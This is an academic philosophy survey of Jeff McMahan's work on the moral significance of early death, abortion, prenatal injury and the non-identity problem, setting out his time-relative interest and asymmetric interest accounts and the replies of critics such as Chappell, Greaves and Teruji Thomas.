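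McMahan's defence is that other views face the same problem. Most people would accept killing a healthy baboon to save a child with its organs. A baboon has a more developed mind than a newborn, so they must explain why the newborn is protected and the baboon is not. McMahan (2007) suggests that people avoid such questions because they sense that their horror of infanticide may be harder to justify than they would like. He also finds some evidence in his book that attitudes to newborns are mixed. Doctors and parents in the United States and Britain used to let some babies with Down's syndrome die of a blocked oesophagus that minor surgery could have repaired, though they would not have considered doing this to an older child.

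We cannot tell from the comparison with the baboon which belief to give up. Someone certain that killing the orphan would be wrong could conclude that killing the baboon is wrong too. She could also defend abortion with Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that a woman may refuse to let a fetus use her body for life support even if it has the same moral status as an adult. A newborn does not use anyone's body this way, so this argument can justify abortion without justifying infanticide.

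### Prenatal injury

McMahan's defence of late abortion seems to make it too easy to justify injuring a fetus. In *Paradoxes of Abortion and Prenatal Injury*, McMahan (2006) notes that many people think a pregnant woman's interests can often justify an abortion but seldom justify a serious injury to her fetus. Yet killing someone is normally worse than injuring them.

In one case in McMahan's 2002 book, a pregnant woman takes a mood-altering drug, knowing that it will make her child sterile in later life. In another, a hospital patient smokes a drug, knowing that the fumes will make the unconscious young adult in the next bed sterile. The harm is the same in both cases. But with the invented weights used earlier, 0.02 for the fetus and 0.9 for the young adult, the fetus's interest in avoiding sterility is forty-five times weaker. It is hard to believe that the pregnant woman's act matters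 so much less.

McMahan argues in the book that we must count all the interests an act affects, including those that do not exist yet. The fetus has little interest in being fertile, but the adult it becomes will have a strong one, and the drug will frustrate it. An abortion frustrates only the fetus's weak interest in living, because it prevents the later interests from existing. McMahan has since come to doubt that this explanation works in many cases of prenatal injury, because an early injury can change which interests a person later has.

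The answer also depends on a difference between prudence and morality. McMahan describes a woman with early Alzheimer's disease who will suffer severe pain when her mind has largely gone. She may reasonably care less about that pain than about pain she would feel now, because her ties to the person who suffers it will be weak. Other people must not discount it in the same way. Similarly, a fetus's weak ties to its future do not entitle anyone to give less weight to the pain it will feel as an adult.

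In his 2019 chapter, McMahan names the two kinds of future interest. Relative to a choice, an interest is *dependent* if it will exist only if we choose a particular way, and *independent* if it will exist whatever we choose. If I set a bomb that injures a child a hundred years from now, the child's interest in avoiding injury is independent of my act. An adult's interest in being fertile is independent of whether his mother takes the drug, as long as he will be born either way. But if she is choosing whether to have an abortion, his interests are dependent on her choice. Dossena uses the same distinction to defend the account against several counterexamples, and argues that independent future interests count both morally and prudentially.

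If we count a person's interests at many times, we need a way to combine them. The philosopher Richard Chappell points out that we cannot simply add them up. Suppose that a twenty-year-old and a forty-year-old both die, and that each would have had twenty more equally good years. The forty-year-old has had an interest in those years for twice as long, but that does not make his death much worse. Chappell proposes that we count only the strongest interest a person has in an event at any time in his life. For the prenatal injury, this is the adult's interest rather than the fetus's. The proposal must also specify which interests to consider, because including those that a dead fetus would have had as an adult would remove most of the discount for early death.

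### Which interests count

Hilary Greaves distinguishes several possible answers, each corresponding to a theory in population ethics about which people count. She argues that each answer has the same difficulties as the matching theory.

- *Only present interests count.* We then have almost no reason to avoid injuring a fetus, or to avoid setting a bomb that will injure someone not yet born.
- *Only actual interests count*, meaning those that exist at some time given what we in fact do. If we save a fetus, its later interests will exist and we will have done it good. If we let it die, they will never exist and nothing will count against our choice. The view therefore cannot tell us which to do.
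- *Only interests that will exist whatever we choose count.* We then have no reason to avoid creating a child whose life will contain nothing but suffering, since the child's interests depend on our creating it.
- *All possible interests count.* The happiness that a fetus would later enjoy then gives us a strong reason against abortion, and the happiness of possible children gives us a similar reason against contraception.

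Nils Holtug argues that McMahan's account relies on the second answer, often called actualism, and therefore treats as insignificant some satisfactions of future interests that seem to matter. This reading is understandable, since McMahan sets aside the interests an abortion would prevent on the ground that they will never exist. McMahan denies that he is an actualist and says he rejected the view in print in the 1990s. He objects that it tends to justify whatever we choose to do. He also rejects the third answer, because it gives no weight to the suffering of a miserable child.

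The third answer does fit McMahan's judgement about The Cure, a case in which a patient can live decades longer but would lose her memories and personality. If she takes the treatment, she will later have strong interests in her new life, but they will exist only because she took it. Richard Chappell, in *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (2019), thinks a defender of McMahan should therefore count only interests that will exist either way, and counting only those would lead her to refuse the treatment.

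Ben Bradley gives a counterexample to this view. Jane persuades Mikey to try a food he has no interest in, and he likes it. His desire to be eating it exists only because he tried it, so on the third answer his decision to try it did him no good. Chappell replies that Bradley confuses interests with desires. Mikey probably already wanted pleasure, even if he did not want this food, and pleasure is good for him whether or not he wants it. So he had an interest in enjoying the food before he tasted it.

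The reply works because Mikey is closely tied to the person who will enjoy the meal a few minutes later. McMahan likewise thinks dependent interests pose no problem when someone already has an interest in those interests existing and being satisfied. The hard cases are those in which no one has such an interest, because the individual either does not yet exist or, like a fetus, has almost no ties to its future self.

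### Suffering Now and Suffering Later

McMahan tests these hard cases with two examples. In both, a fetus that has just begun to exist has a condition that will kill it painlessly unless someone treats it immediately.

In *Suffering Now*, the treatment will cause the fetus moderate suffering for a few weeks. It will then live for some years that are neither good nor bad, followed by many years of happiness. In *Suffering Later*, the treatment will give the fetus a few weeks of mild pleasure, followed by some neutral years and then months of intense suffering before it dies. No one will be able to prevent this suffering once the fetus has been saved.

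McMahan expects most people to think that we should treat the fetus in Suffering Now, and he believes that we should not treat it in Suffering Later. If only present interests counted, we would have to reverse both judgements. The fetus has almost no present interest in happiness or suffering many years away, so our choice would depend on the next few weeks, which are bad in Suffering Now and good in Suffering Later. Counting independent interests as well would not change this, because the fetus will have later interests only if we save it. The judgements make sense only if some dependent interests give us reasons.

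We may also need dependent interests to explain why prenatal injury is wrong. In *Pregnancy Options*, a pregnant woman will have frequent episodes of mild pain for the rest of her life unless she has an abortion or takes a pill. The pill would injure the fetus and cause it similar pain throughout its adult life. If she were choosing only between the pill and doing nothing, the adult's interest in avoiding pain would be independent. Because she can also have an abortion, McMahan thinks we should treat that interest as dependent. Yet taking the pill still seems wrong. This weakens the 2002 explanation considerably, since many women who could injure a fetus could also end the pregnancy.

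A fetus's later interests include interests in being happy, which raises a difficulty for McMahan. If these count as much as its interests in avoiding pain, they give us a strong reason not to have an abortion, and the permissive view may be wrong.

### The Asymmetric Interest Account

McMahan responds by treating suffering and benefits differently. Many people accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that we have a reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one just because she would be happy. McMahan extends this asymmetry to dependent interests in general. When no one has a present interest in whether a dependent interest comes to exist, we have a reason to prevent it if it is an interest in avoiding suffering and would be frustrated, but no reason to create it if it is an interest in a benefit and would be satisfied.

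He combines this asymmetry with his account of death and calls the result the Asymmetric Interest Account. On this view, our reason to prevent an individual's future suffering is as strong as her interest in avoiding it will be when it happens, but our reason to give her a future benefit is only as strong as her present interest in having it. A fetus's later pain therefore counts in full, while its later happiness counts for almost nothing. This explains why it can be wrong to injure a fetus and permissible to kill it.

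It also seems to imply that we should let most fetuses die. Suppose a fetus will have benefits worth 100 and suffering worth 30 if it lives. Our reason to prevent the suffering has a strength of 30. If the benefits are given a weight of 0.02, our reason to keep the fetus alive has a strength of only 2.

McMahan avoids this result by distinguishing two ways a benefit can matter. It has *reason-giving weight* if the prospect of it gives us a reason to provide it, and *offsetting weight* if it can make up for a harm. A benefit can have offsetting weight without giving us any reason to provide it. In most lives, happiness alternates with suffering and compensates the person for it. In the example, the benefits offset all the suffering, so we have no reason to end the life and a weak reason to let it continue. For the same reason, the procreation asymmetry does not imply that we should avoid having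 children whose lives will contain some pain.

Happiness can compensate an individual for suffering in this way only if she has psychological ties between the times when she suffers and the times when she is happy. McMahan calls a being *unconnected* if it has hardly any psychological ties to itself even from one moment to the next, and so none over longer periods. Some animals are like this, and perhaps some human beings with severe cognitive impairments. A normal fetus is not, because it will later develop strong ties between different parts of its life. Suppose an unconnected animal will have periods of mild suffering and longer periods of pleasure. The pleasure cannot compensate it for the suffering, because it is relevantly like another animal's pleasure. It then seems hard to justify letting the animal live, or causing such animals to exist.

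McMahan answers that in such beings pleasure can offset suffering without compensating anyone, even when one animal has the pleasure and another the suffering. He agrees with critics of utilitarianism that persons are not mere containers for pleasure and pain, but he thinks unconnected beings are. The limits on trading one person's suffering for another's happiness therefore do not apply to them. This makes it permissible to let unconnected animals live, but only by giving up the idea that an animal's suffering matters in a way that another animal's pleasure cannot cancel.

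Suffering Now is also a problem for the account. The later happiness may offset the early suffering and make the treatment permissible, but it gives us almost no reason to treat the fetus, which seems to be what we ought to do. Injuries that take away benefits without causing pain, such as sterility, raise a similar problem when abortion is also an option. To explain why inflicting them is wrong, we seem to need a reason to give the future person greater benefits instead of smaller ones, even though her interests in both are dependent.

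McMahan therefore prefers a Weak Asymmetry, on which dependent interests in benefits do give us reasons. These reasons are weaker than our reasons to provide the same benefits to someone with a present interest in them, and weaker than our reasons to prevent comparable suffering. The later happiness in Suffering Now then gives us a reason to treat the fetus. The same kind of reason counts against abortion and in favour of having children, so how permissive a view of abortion McMahan can defend depends on how weak he takes such reasons to be.

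## The child who would have led a different life

In 2002, McMahan argued that prenatal injury is wrong because it frustrates strong interests the child will have later in life. He now thinks this explanation often fails, because an injury that changes a life from birth also changes what the person comes to care about. He describes a woman who refuses to take folic acid early in pregnancy, although it would reduce the risk of spina bifida, a condition in which part of the spine protrudes through the baby's back. She also has a sauna every day, knowing that this raises the risk. Her daughter is born with a serious case. If the woman had acted differently, the same child would have been born without the condition.

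The daughter needs special treatment all her life, and her condition limits what she can do. As a result, she meets different people, takes up a different career, and has children with someone she would otherwise never have met. Her life is worth living, but it is less good overall than the one she would have had without spina bifida.

### The Divergent Lives Problem

Suppose the daughter, now forty, imagines that other life. It would have been better, but it would not have included her husband and children, and her character and aims would have been different. McMahan thinks she could reasonably be glad to have the life she has. In what he calls the Divergent Lives Problem, a person can rationally prefer her actual life to a better one she could have had.

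In *It Might Have Been!*, an unfinished draft, McMahan distinguishes generic interests, which a person would have in any life, from distinctive interests, which concern the particular people and projects in her actual life. Avoiding suffering is a generic interest, while the success of her marriage is a distinctive one. He thinks most of our interests are distinctive, and an early injury affects which of them we form. If a prenatal injury leaves a child with clumsy hands, she may become a philosophy professor and never want to be a concert pianist, so the injury frustrates no such ambition.

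In his 2002 explanation, McMahan assumed that the child would have the same interests with or without the injury. But most of the daughter's interests exist only because she has spina bifida, and her actual life satisfies them better than the healthier life would have. She may never have a self-interested reason to regret the injury. As a baby she has hardly any ties to either future, and by the time she has strong interests, they depend on the life she is leading. McMahan still thinks her mother acted wrongly, but he needs a different explanation.

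An injury to an adult also changes the course of a life, but it frustrates strong interests the adult already has. The 2002 explanation can also hold when a prenatal injury has no effect until adulthood, as with the drug that makes a child sterile in later life. The child grows up with the same attachments with or without the injury, and may already want children when he discovers that he cannot have them. In reply to early versions of the problem, Parfit similarly suggested that his own example could involve only delayed harms.

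McMahan nevertheless finds the problem in Pregnancy Options, where a pill would spare a pregnant woman mild pain but give her child similar pain in adulthood. He argues that if she takes the pill, the child cannot later complain that another choice would have better satisfied his interests, since many of those interests concern a partner, friends and a career that he would not otherwise have had. This argument is less convincing here than in the spina bifida case, because the child is already an adult with strong ties to the years just ahead when the pain begins. The pain therefore frustrates an interest that he would have had anyway.

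The same change of attitude can occur without any injury. McMahan imagines a young philosopher who fails to get a job she wants in a prestigious department and takes one elsewhere. At first she reasonably regrets this. Later she has a child with one of her new colleagues, and can no longer wish that she had got the better job. If identity were all that mattered, she would have reason to go on regretting it, because the better life would still have been hers. McMahan concludes that identity is not what matters when we compare our lives with those we might have had, just as Parfit concluded from Division that it is not what matters over time. McMahan thinks two other things matter in the comparison: how much of what we now care about the other life would have contained, and how similar to our actual selves we would have been in it.

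David Velleman goes further and argues that it is irrational to regret what might have been. He also thinks that something harms a person only if it makes her worse off than she was before. McMahan objects that killing someone would then not harm her, because she would no longer exist to be worse off. Bringing someone into existence in constant agony would not harm her either, because she was not better off before.

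### Conceiving a different child

McMahan compares the woman who refused folic acid with another who ignores her doctor's advice to take it for several months before conceiving. She conceives at once and has a child with spina bifida. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, without the condition. The child she did have cannot say that her mother's decision was worse for her, because without it she would never have existed. This is an example of Parfit's non-identity problem, the problem of explaining what is wrong with an act that leads to a worse-off person when that person would not otherwise have existed.

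McMahan and Savulescu (2023), in *Reasons and Reproduction*, give a real example. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, Public Health England advised people returning from affected areas to wait three months before conceiving, because the virus can cause cognitive disability in the child. Couples who waited had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so waiting did not protect a child from Zika. McMahan and Savulescu nevertheless think these couples had a strong reason to wait.

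In both of McMahan's spina bifida cases, a mother's choice leads to a child with spina bifida when she could have had a child with a better life. The child who exists has a life worth living and may have no self-interested reason to regret her mother's choice. In the first case, the same child would have had the better life, so the injury made her life as a whole worse, whereas in the second, a different child would have had it. McMahan thinks this difference matters much less than it seems to, because a fetus has so few ties to its future that even its own better life is like another person's in the relevant way.

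Philosophers who discuss such cases distinguish three kinds of reason:

- A *narrow person-affecting* reason is a reason to do what is better for someone, or to avoid what is worse for someone.
- A *wide person-affecting* reason is a reason to do what is good for someone, or to avoid what is bad for someone, even if it is not better or worse for them. Creating a person with a happy life is good for her, but not better for her.
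- An *impersonal* reason is a reason to bring about a better outcome, whether or not it is good or better for anyone.

The woman who conceived at once had no narrow person-affecting reason to wait for her child's sake. If she had a reason to wait, it must have been wide person-affecting or impersonal.

McMahan and Savulescu test these distinctions by comparing two ways of having a deaf child. They assume, for the sake of argument, that deafness is normally a disadvantage. Parents could select an embryo that will be deaf, or cause deafness by editing the genes of an embryo that would otherwise develop into a hearing child. Only the editing is worse for the child who will exist. If all our reasons were narrow, there would be nothing wrong with selecting the deaf embryo, or even with creating someone whose life is miserable. If they were all impersonal, selection and editing would be equally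 wrong. We would also usually have a stronger reason to create a new person than to save someone's life, because a whole life normally contains more good than the remainder of an existing one.

McMahan and Savulescu accept both kinds of reason and hold that the narrow ones are generally stronger. They conclude that, at least in some cases, we therefore have a significant reason to prevent a genetic disorder by editing an embryo instead of selecting another one. They also reply to the objection that editing is not unequivocally better for the person who develops from the embryo. But their conclusion is in tension with what McMahan says about spina bifida. A genetic change can alter a whole life from birth, and a person who grows up with the disorder may have no reason to wish that her parents had removed it. For such disorders, the reason to edit should be little stronger than the reason to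 select another embryo.

### The No-Difference View

Parfit defended the No-Difference View, on which a bad effect matters just as much morally when it leaves nobody worse off as when it leaves somebody worse off. He supported this view with a choice between two medical programs. One would test women before they conceive and treat those with a certain condition. These women would then conceive different children from the ones they would otherwise have had, and these children would not suffer intermittent pain throughout life. The other program would test pregnant women and spare the children they are already carrying the same pain. Each would prevent 1,000 cases a year, but there is money for only one. Parfit thought the programs equally worthwhile, although only cancelling the second would be worse for particular children.

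McMahan finds this convincing but denies that it supports the No-Difference View in general. He uses two pairs of cases to argue for a more limited conclusion.

In the first pair of cases, a pregnant woman injures her fetus for some minor benefit to herself. The injury changes the child's whole life and gives him a lifetime well-being of 1,000 instead of 1,300. A second woman must choose which of two frozen embryos to implant. The embryos are genetically identical except that one has a disorder. That embryo would become a person with a lifetime well-being of 1,000, and the other would become a person with 1,300. She chooses the embryo with the disorder for a similar minor benefit. McMahan holds that there is no significant moral difference between the two acts.

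The second pair is McMahan's earlier choice between saving a sixty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, and creating a person who will live to eighty instead of a different person who would have died at sixty. McMahan thinks we have a stronger reason to save the sixty-year-old, but the No-Difference View implies that the reasons are equally strong.

McMahan explains these judgements by distinguishing two ways something can be worse for a person. It can make her life as a whole less good, or it can frustrate her interests.

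| What we do or fail to do | Loss | Worse for someone's life as a whole? | Worse for someone's interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injure the fetus | 300 units | Yes | Probably not, on balance |
| Implant the embryo with the disorder | 300 units | No | No |
| Fail to save the sixty-year-old | 20 years | Yes | Yes |
| Fail to create the longer-lived person | 20 years | No | No |

The sixty-year-old already has strong ties to the years he would lose, so his death frustrates a strong interest. The injured child loses more well-being than he gains, but has no strong interest in the life he would have led otherwise. McMahan concludes that narrow person-affecting reasons are especially strong only when someone's interests are at stake. When an act is worse for someone only in the sense that it makes her life as a whole less good, the narrow reason against it is about as strong as an impersonal or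 wide one.

He explains Parfit's medical programs in the same way. Cancelling the tests for pregnant women would make 1,000 children's lives less good, but he thinks these children would probably never have a self-interested reason to regret it. At one point he adds that cancelling the tests would not frustrate any interest they ever have. This claim is too strong, since avoiding pain is his own example of an interest that people have in any life. To defend his explanation, he must claim that their other interests outweigh the frustration of this one.

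### What McMahan concedes

McMahan concedes that most people think it is worse to injure a fetus than to choose the less well-off embryo. If the two acts are alike, we must take either prenatal injury less seriously or the choice of embryo more seriously. He mainly favours the second answer, because he thinks our reason to create a better-off person instead of a less well-off one is much stronger than most people believe. But in his draft he also allows that our reason not to injure a fetus may be somewhat weaker than we supposed, and he accepts that it is weaker than our reason not to cause the same later harm to someone who is already a person.

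This makes the procreation asymmetry harder to defend. We would have a strong reason to create a happy person rather than a less happy one, but no reason to create the same happy person rather than no one.

If killing a fetus is nearly the same as preventing its existence, this also has an awkward implication for abortion. Suppose a pregnant woman has injured her fetus, but can still expect the child to have a life worth living. If she has an abortion, she will conceive a healthy child instead. Common-sense morality favours continuing the pregnancy, but this view gives her a strong reason to have the abortion and replace a less well-off person with a better-off one. She no longer has this reason if she does not plan to have another child.

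McMahan adds a qualification about suffering. Suppose we can either spare an existing person long and intense suffering, or create someone who will not suffer this way instead of someone who would. It is no longer obvious that we have a much stronger reason to help the existing person. McMahan suggests that whether an outcome is worse for someone matters less when the outcome is suffering than when it is the loss of a benefit. This may be another reason Parfit's medical programs seem equally worthwhile, since both prevent pain.

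### Saving newborns and creating people

If dying at once is nearly the same as never existing, our reason to save a newborn depends partly on what reason we have to create happy people. A strong reason to create them would also be a reason to save her, even if her present interest in living is weak. If we have no such reason, our reason to save her may depend mainly on that weak interest. McMahan made the same comparison in the Three-Option Case when he treated the newborn's later life as a noncomparative benefit.

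In *Topics in Population Ethics*, Teruji Thomas (2016) bases a method on this link. He proposes that we first choose a theory about creating people and then apply it to the stages of a single life, treating stages with no psychological ties between them as if they belonged to different people. For stages with partial ties, he considers different thresholds for how strong the ties must be for the stages to count as one person's, and averages the results. He stresses that the link depends on weak ties and not on early death as such, so a being that began to exist with strong ties to its future would lose a great deal by dying at once.

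In Thomas's main example, a doctor can save either Teddy, a newborn, or Robert, who is twenty. Whoever survives will live to sixty and gain ten units of well-being a year. Thomas supposes that a newborn has a full stake in his first three years, half a stake in the next twelve and none after that. Teddy's death then deprives him of 30 + 60 = 90 units, while Robert's deprives him of 400.

Thomas next treats the young child and the adult as different people, dividing the well-being of the years from three to fifteen equally between them:

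| | If the doctor saves Teddy | If the doctor saves Robert |
|---|---|---|
| Young Teddy | 90 | 0 |
| Old Teddy | 510 | Never exists |
| Young Robert | 90 | 90 |
| Old Robert | 110 | 510 |
| Total | 800 | 600 |
| Total without Old Teddy | 290 | 600 |

The question is now whether to create Old Teddy when this helps Young Teddy but harms Old Robert more. Different population theories give different answers:

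- *Total utilitarianism* counts everyone's well-being equally, so the doctor should save Teddy, by 800 to 600.
- *Complex necessitarianism*, a theory Thomas constructs to match McMahan's judgements, gives no weight to the happiness of an extra person when the alternative is that no one takes their place. The doctor should save Robert, by 600 to 290.
- *Regret minimization*, which Thomas slightly prefers, asks whether the people who exist after we choose an option would have been better off overall under another. If the doctor saves Teddy, the four people have 800 units, and they would otherwise have had 600. If she saves Robert, the three people have 600, and they would otherwise have had 290. Neither choice is regrettable, so she may save either patient.

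Regret minimization departs from McMahan's view that the doctor ought to save the adult. Thomas doubts the intuition behind that view because McMahan's original example involves a pregnant woman and her fetus, and their special relationship may influence our judgement. He also imagines that the doctor saves the fetus, who grows up to have a rich life. He thinks it then seems repugnant to say that it would have been better if the mother had lived and her child had never existed. He admits that relying only on such hindsight would be a mistake, because what we ought to do would then depend on what we actually did.

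Complex necessitarianism implies the combination of judgements that McMahan finds hard to explain. If each of two options creates a different person, the theory counts the well-being of both in full, so we should choose the embryo with a well-being of 1,300 over the one with 1,000. If the alternative is to create no one, the theory gives the well-being of 1,300 no weight. The two judgements are therefore consistent, but Thomas calls the theory ad hoc, and it does not explain why we should accept both.

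Thomas also shows that a version of the non-identity problem can arise when we choose whom to save. A vet can save only one of two newborn horses, Tammy and Tommy, whose psychological ties extend no more than a year ahead. Either would live for twenty years and gain ten units a year, except that Tommy would gain nothing in his last year. Their present interests in living are equally strong, but the vet should clearly save Tammy. If we treat distant stages of a horse's life as different individuals, the choice is like the one between the two embryos. Tammy's better final year gives the vet a reason to save her, even though neither newborn has a present interest in that year.

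McMahan has not yet published his full treatment of these questions. According to Corpus Christi College, his Oxford college, he is writing *The Ethics of Creating, Preserving, and Ending Lives*. It will consider whether the expectation that someone would have a life worth living gives us a reason to create them, and whether it is wrong to create a well-off person when we could create a better-off one instead. The University of Oxford's *Jeff McMahan* page also lists *The Values of Lives* as in press. In 2019, he said that book would include a longer version of his chapter on early death.
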